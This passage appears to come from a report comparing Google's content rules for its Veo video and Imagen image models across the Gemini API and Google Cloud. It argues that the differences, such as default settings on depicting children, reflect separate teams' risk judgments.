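The rules may differ because different teams at Google weighed the same risks and reached different conclusions. Greater trust in business customers than in people with only an API key cannot explain the differences, because Veo's rules on children in videos made from text were looser on the Gemini API than on Google Cloud. A belief that video is riskier than still pictures cannot explain them on its own either, because on the Gemini API Veo allowed children by default and Imagen did not.
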